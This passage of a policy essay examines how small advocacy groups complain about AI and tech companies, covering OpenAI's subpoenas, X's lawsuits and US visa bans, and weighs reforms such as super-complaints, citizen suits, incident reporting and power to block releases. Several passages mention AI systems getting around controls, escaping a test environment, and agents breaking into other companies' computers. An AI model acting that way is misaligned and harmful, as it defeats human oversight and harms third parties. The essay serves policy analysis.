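Long cases are especially hard for a small group. Schrems sued Meta in 2014 for a full copy of the data it held on him and won in Austria's Supreme Court in December 2025. His separate dispute over data transfers cost an estimated €10 million or more, nearly eight times what noyb spends in a year. noyb must also choose between kinds of work. When the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR, noyb lobbied more, which it says left fewer resources for other matters.

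The Midas Project is even smaller. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes Tyler Johnston as its founder and only employee. Four months after that article, the group accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law, SB 53. One person could do this because the work was mostly comparing documents OpenAI had published. A group this small could not handle a lawsuit with years of document requests.

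Groups also differ in where their money comes from. noyb gets about three quarters of its income from members' fees and single donations, mostly from individuals. Another fifth comes from foundations and Austria's social affairs ministry. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, depends much more on foundations. Its *Supporters & finances* shows that foundations provided about 60% of its income in 2025, and individual donors about a quarter. Corporate support fell by half that year after the group lost a major donor. Relying on a few foundations is riskier than relying on thousands of small donors, because a group may have to drop a subject when a foundation loses interest in it.

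### Do donors choose the targets?

In 2025 OpenAI suggested that a rival might be behind some of its critics. Elon Musk, a competitor, was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, which several nonprofits also opposed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was examining who had funded newly active critics and whether they had coordinated with Musk, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI also asked the groups about contacts with Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

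The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied receiving money from Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Johnston as saying that if OpenAI had simply asked, he would have answered "man I wish".

A rival that paid groups to file complaints would presumably expect them to leave its own products alone. Public Citizen criticised OpenAI's restructuring, but in November 2026 it sued both OpenAI and Musk's AI business. noyb takes money from an Austrian ministry, yet in 2025 it complained to the European Commission about budget cuts at Austria's data protection authority. These examples make it less likely that funders can buy protection, though they give no information about other groups' finances.

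Donors can influence a group without choosing its targets. If a foundation offers grants for work on children's online safety, groups will probably file more complaints about children, even if the foundation never names a company. A group that relies on small donations has a reason to pick cases its supporters will understand and care about.

Who paid for a complaint matters most when a group asks officials to trust its private tests or its estimate of a risk, and much less when anyone can check the evidence, as with the Midas Project's allegation.

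### Why some harms attract more complaints

noyb has published the criteria it uses to choose cases. It looks for practices that affect many people, a high chance of success and a large result for the effort, so it aims at the biggest companies. It also considers the timing, the country, the cost and the complainant. noyb warns that "lost cases can backfire", although it will take a riskier case to settle an unclear point of law.

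Privacy and child safety cases often meet these criteria. A parent can show a court their child's chats with a bot, and a privacy group can cite a detailed law. The FTC's current leaders are also more receptive to complaints about children. Loss of control over an AI system, however, often leaves no injured person and little public evidence.

noyb's own list of projects fits this pattern. noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists three AI projects, on Meta's training data, X's training data and ChatGPT's false statements about people. In 2025 it again listed three: ChatGPT, Meta's training data and an AI feature on the dating app Bumble. All six concern personal data. But noyb works only on data protection, so the count mainly reflects its specialism.

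American consumer and technology groups can complain about a wider range of subjects. In 2025 their best-known complaints to the FTC about AI concerned Replika, therapist chatbots, Grok's sexual images and Meta's advertising. None was mainly about loss of control or the theft of a model. But these four are a poor sample, because journalists also prefer stories with sympathetic victims and may overlook other filings.

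The pattern changed somewhat in 2026. The Midas Project made its allegation about OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards in February, and four nonprofits sued to halt frontier development in November. SB 53 had given groups a more useful law to cite, and the attack on Hugging Face later gave them better evidence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had no such law to cite in its 2023 complaint about GPT-4. The shortage of complaints about frontier risks is therefore probably due as much to a lack of useful law and evidence as to the groups' preference for sympathetic clients.

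### OpenAI's subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man came to Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, which a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside the case. OpenAI issued subpoenas in its dispute with Musk. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received one, according to an NBC News report that Futurism cites.

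Besides information about the groups' dealings with Musk, OpenAI wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a personal subpoena as well as one for the organisation. In an account reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says that a sheriff's deputy served him at dinner time and that OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, then still a bill.

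Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said using a sheriff to deliver them was standard procedure. OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about funding, since evidence that Musk was secretly paying its critics might have helped its defence, and one of the seven groups had filed a brief supporting his case. But the other six had no part in the lawsuit, and a nonprofit's conversations with legislators about a safety bill have little obvious connection to it. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

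The groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them and that the legal work had slowed them down. This is a serious burden for an organisation with one employee, even if a court later narrows the demands.

The Midas Project and Encode kept criticising OpenAI after it subpoenaed them. Six months later, the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53, and Encode's Nathan Calvin publicly disputed its defence. The subpoenas may still have deterred other groups, but a group that quietly decided to criticise a different company instead would be hard to identify.

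### X's lawsuits against its critics

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies hate speech and misinformation online. X accused CCDH of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. It claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by using software to collect posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X did not sue for libel, which would have required it to show that the research was false.

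A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeals judges also seemed sceptical at a hearing, where one doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. An AI company could bring a similar claim against researchers who run thousands of automated tests on a chatbot.

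Even a nonprofit with a good defence can spend heavily on a lawsuit. X has also sued Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, in several countries. In December 2025 an American appeals court let X continue its cases in Ireland and Singapore because Media Matters had waited too long to ask a court to stop them. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that the group says it has spent millions of dollars on the fight. Paying a bill of that size from a year's income would force noyb to give up most of its other work.

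### Visa restrictions on campaigners

Governments can also pressure complainants. On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* identifies them as Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who lead the German group HateAid; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The department accused them of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to suppress views they opposed, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*. The department relied on a law that lets officials exclude people whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy.

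Ahmed had the most to lose because he lives in Washington as a permanent resident, with a wife and child who he says are American citizens. He sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. In September 2026 another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed his case. She thought he "very well may have valid causes of action" but concluded that an appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the protection in place for five more business days so that he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it.

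A group of technology researchers had more success against the wider policy. In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended it, finding that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. The government had said it was fighting foreign censorship, but Boasberg replied that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation" (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). In November the court confirmed that the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph of the policy.

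There is some evidence that the restrictions discouraged people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* says that fear of the policy led some researchers to cut back their work or withdraw from public advocacy. The institute represents the researchers, so it has an interest in showing harm, but the claim is plausible for people whose homes and jobs depend on a visa. CCDH carried on, and in 2026 it published an estimate that Grok had generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026). An organisation whose leader is already a target may have less reason to hold back than a foreign researcher the government hasn't noticed.

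### Subscribers who sued over a slowdown

People can also use private lawsuits to oppose safety measures. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. The Associated Press reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mostly on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it. They say a slower pace makes subscriptions less valuable.

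American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, and it lets customers sue if they lose money as a result. The subscribers therefore don't need to persuade a regulator to help them. Their stake is also much easier to describe than that of someone who fears a catastrophe, because each of them has paid for a product.

The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. They can point to the same-day endorsements and to Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law, which suggests he saw a legal risk. They can also cite the statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. But Amodei wanted the waiver for safety conversations, which need not include a deal on pace, and publicly supporting an idea does not necessarily mean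 promising to carry it out. Their losses may be even harder to prove. OpenAI released a new flagship model two months after the essay, so its customers would have to show that they would otherwise have had something better.

The suit could still make companies more cautious about making safety commitments. A company's lawyers may advise it to avoid joint announcements or promises that depend on what its rivals do. That would weaken the kind of coordination that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted.

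The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. But the companies would struggle to get the exemption. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to let the companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

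## Which changes would let complaints reach frontier risks?

The Midas Project has received no public answer to its February 2026 allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Lawmakers could give such groups a right to an answer, a right to sue or access to better evidence, all of which have been tried in other fields. But none of these can prevent a catastrophe unless an official also has the power to stop a dangerous model in time.

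### A duty to answer

Government-designated consumer groups in Britain already have a right to an answer. Under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, they can file a super-complaint about any feature of a market that appears to be significantly harming consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which now receives these complaints, must publish a response within 90 days stating what action, if any, it will take.

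Citizens Advice, an advice charity, filed a super-complaint on 28 September 2018 about the "loyalty penalty", the higher prices that long-standing customers pay for services such as home insurance and mobile phones. The CMA replied 82 days later. It agreed that customers in five markets were overpaying by about £4 billion a year, and it recommended reforms. In January 2022, more than three years after the complaint, a rule took effect requiring home and motor insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than a new customer would get. The financial regulator was already looking at insurance pricing, so the complaint probably sped up this reform rather than starting it.

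If California had a similar deadline, the Midas Project would have had a reply by about mid-May. Even a refusal would have shown other developers whether they may use a system card to settle the meaning of an ambiguous safety framework, and a court might have been able to review it. Requiring the agency to consider listed factors and give reasons could supply the legal standards that were missing when EPIC sued the FTC.

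Britain extended super-complaints to online services at the end of 2025. Ofcom's *Statement and Guidance* (2026) explains that eligible organisations can complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about services that create a material risk of significant harm or restrict free expression. The government does not pick these organisations in advance. To be eligible, according to Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints*, an organisation must represent users or the public, be independent of the services, regularly contribute expertise to public debate, and be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance.

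Ofcom's interim guidance asked for "current, objective, and verifiable evidence", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released interim guidance on super-complaints under Online Safety Act*. A group complaining about a single company also had to explain why that company was important enough to justify a complaint. The consumer group Which? (2025) warned that Ofcom's draft rules would make it "very challenging" even for organisations with robust evidence to complain. Similar rules would seriously hinder complaints about frontier AI, because outsiders seldom have test results and there are so few developers that most complaints would concern only one.

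A prompt answer also achieves little if the regulator lacks the power or money to act. In 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights named the right to an effective remedy, equality and privacy as three key principles for regulating AI, according to the Open Rights Group. Regulators had told the committee in February that a lack of resources was the biggest hurdle to regulating AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* adds that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none specialises in it. A complainant may therefore have to work out which regulator to ask before any of them owes a reply. The committee's principles also mainly help people an AI system has already treated badly, and a catastrophic risk may have no such victim yet.

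### Letting groups sue

American environmental laws have let private groups enforce them since 1970. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a group whose members have a stake in a river can sue a factory that breaks its pollution permit. The group must first give 60 days' notice to the factory, the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the state. The factory can use that time to comply, and the government can block the private suit by diligently pursuing its own case. If the group wins, the judge can order the factory to obey its permit, pay a penalty to the US Treasury and cover the group's legal costs.

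In 1992, Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, a waste company in South Carolina that exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. Laidlaw then asked the state to sue it. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 just before the notice period ran out. A federal judge held that this was not diligent prosecution, so the group's case could go ahead, and later imposed a penalty of $405,800. In 2000 the US Supreme Court ruled that the group had standing because its members had stopped swimming and fishing in the river out of reasonable concern about the pollution, even though the judge had found no proven harm to the river.

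Such suits are workable mainly because the polluter must supply the evidence. Permit holders must measure their own discharges and file regular public reports, and a false report is a crime. A group only has to compare the reported discharges with the permit's limits. The economists Wendy Naysnerski and Tom Tietenberg found in 1992 that private environmental enforcement was concentrated under the Clean Water Act, where violations were easy to prove and courts could impose penalties. It is less clear how much cleaner the suits have made the water, or whether they add to official enforcement or partly replace it.

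Frontier AI has no such permits or reports. A right to sue over breaches of SB 53 would give companies another reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, so legislators would first have to set minimum requirements. They could also make developers regularly publish how often their models got around controls, using a state definition so that the public could compare companies. But a company could lower its count by not looking for such cases, so the law would also have to require monitoring, as pollution law does.

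Standing is also a problem in federal court. Laidlaw's neighbours used a particular river, but everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that Congress cannot create standing just by giving people a right to sue. State legislatures have more freedom. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to certain toxic chemicals. If no public prosecutor takes up a case, anyone can sue to enforce the law in state court after giving 60 days' notice, even if they were not injured themselves. California could add a similar clause to SB 53.

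A law letting citizens sue AI developers would need to cover violations that have already ended. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over a violation that is entirely in the past. Under such a rule, a developer whose AI agents spent two days breaking into other companies' computers could end the case by showing that it had fixed the problem.

Even a good citizen suit can be slow. Two groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over air pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas, relying largely on the company's own records. The company's last appeal failed in 2025. Citizen suits might therefore improve how developers test and monitor their models, but they cannot stop a particular release.

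### Getting evidence out of the companies

The public learned of most of this year's serious AI incidents because a company chose to disclose them. A legal duty to report more of them would help. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 apparently did not. Officials would still need to publish enough about an incident for people outside government to base a complaint on it.

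Aviation offers an encouraging example. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes their names and publishes the reports in a database. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Anonymity would be harder to protect at an AI company, where perhaps a dozen people know about a failed test.

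Lawmakers could require agencies to acknowledge any warning they receive from an AI company's employee and publish a summary without identifying details, which advocacy groups could then cite. They could also pay people who take the risk of reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

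Independent researchers need protection too, as X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate showed. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a legal safe harbour for people who test generative AI platforms, and rewards for those who find safety flaws. It argues that companies test models before release but do too little afterwards. These measures would help with products anyone can use, but models that a company keeps to itself need an auditor or official with access to them.

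The FRONTIER Act's July text requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. NetChoice, a technology industry lobby group, objects that the FRONTIER Act's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The bill lets companies black out sensitive material and provides for rules on how they must justify doing so. That is a reasonable compromise if somebody who has seen the full document can challenge the justification.

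### Power to act before release

Because new models arrive faster than most remedies, a complaint can be timely only if an official can order a company to wait.

Drug regulation shows what this power can achieve. Around 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative, because its maker had not provided enough evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. The company had to show that thalidomide was safe, so Kelsey could refuse approval without proving that it was dangerous.

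Delay also does harm. Patients wait for drugs that turn out to be safe, and they would also wait longer for the benefits of a model that could speed up medical research. Officials might also use the power to favour companies they like. These are good reasons to require published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal, but any licence raises the same problems.

Congress has moved quickly towards letting the government block the release of AI models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the draft would give no agency a veto over a model's release. By early December there were three serious frontier AI bills, and Hashim and colleagues report that all of them would let the government block dangerous models.

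| Bill | Who tests the models | Power over release | Closest thing to a role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Licensed private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Published frameworks, and reports to state attorneys general who ask for them (July text) |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verifiers | Developers need approval before release | None reported |
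| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Developers liable when models take unintended actions against third parties |

None of the three is known to give advocacy groups a right to complain, sue or receive an answer. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE AI Act's sponsors mention such a right, although a summary can easily leave out a procedural clause. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could help a company like Hugging Face, which could claim for its own losses, but it would do little for a nonprofit that has no losses to claim.

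Legislators have considered other AI bills that would help people sue after they have been harmed. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would let individuals sue when an algorithm violates their rights under the act, according to a legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers.

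All three frontier bills leave stronger state laws in place. This matters to complainants because state attorneys general have recently been more receptive than the FTC. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws. If that draft had passed, groups might have gained a federal regulator with strong powers but lost the officials most willing to listen to them.

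The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for OpenAI to release about nine flagship models at its current pace. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In the same announcement, Representative Don Beyer invited comments on the bill.

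Advocacy groups could use that invitation to ask for the right to petition for an emergency order and get a written answer within days. Nuclear law has a stronger precedent, which lets anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a hearing and take part in it as a party. A similar right under the MONITOR Act would let outsiders challenge a developer's evidence before release, though each hearing would lengthen the wait for release. In Britain, the Open Rights Group wants an independent watchdog that can block AI deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

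### Complaints written with AI

A duty to answer complaints takes more work to meet as complaints get easier to write. In June 2026 Ireland's data protection authority, which already had a growing backlog, reported a surge in complaints that people had compiled with AI. Its commissioners asked the public to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

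A regulator would do better to limit the length of complaints and ask for a few specifics (the model, the date, the rule the company allegedly broke and the evidence) than to reject complaints because AI helped write them. AI can help someone with little money or poor English describe a real problem, and a complaint written by a lawyer without AI can still be baseless. Software could group complaints about the same conduct, so that 5,000 copies of a campaign letter needed only one investigation. Staff could then rank the groups by how severe and how reversible the harm would be, because ranking them by number of complaints would favour popular grievances over an obscure report that a model had escaped its test environment.

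Triage can also shut out people with good evidence. An employee may have to leave out the details that make a report convincing, because they would reveal who wrote it. A foreign victim may not know which American law to cite. A system that gives priority to established organisations would favour large consumer groups over one as small as the Midas Project. Britain's online safety rules partly address this. The government widened them to admit newer expert groups as well as those with a long record, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Ofcom will also take 15 days instead of 30 to check the eligibility of a group that has qualified before. A regulator could guard against mistakes by having staff reread a random sample of rejected complaints.

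### The case against more complaints

New rights to complain or sue attract people who want to use them for purposes other than oversight. California's Proposition 65 produced a steady business in settlements over missing warning labels, and many companies now post warnings whether or not they are needed. The state responded in 2001 by requiring private enforcers to consult an expert and certify that their case has merit. Competitors can abuse complaints too, as drug companies have done by petitioning the FDA to try to delay cheaper rivals. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the agency rejected about nine in ten such petitions between 2011 and 2015. Since 2007, federal law has generally barred the FDA from delaying a rival's approval because of a petition unless public health requires it. A frontier AI law could likewise require complainants to disclose their funding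 and let officials dismiss weak complaints quickly, and it could let releases go ahead while complaints are reviewed.

Judges in California and New York might also read the same safety framework differently and give a developer incompatible orders. Congress could send all such cases to one court and let the regulator take over a private suit, as the government can in effect do under the Clean Water Act. But Laidlaw's arrangement with South Carolina shows why a judge should check that the regulator's case is genuine.

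Secrecy is harder to deal with. A group trying to show that a model can help make a biological weapon may need test results that would be dangerous to publish. In national security cases, British courts sometimes appoint "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the party who cannot see it. They generally cannot discuss that evidence with the person they represent, which makes the evidence difficult to rebut. An advocacy group would be in a somewhat better position than a terrorism suspect, because its case would usually depend on technical knowledge that a cleared expert could also have, rather than on facts that only the group knew.
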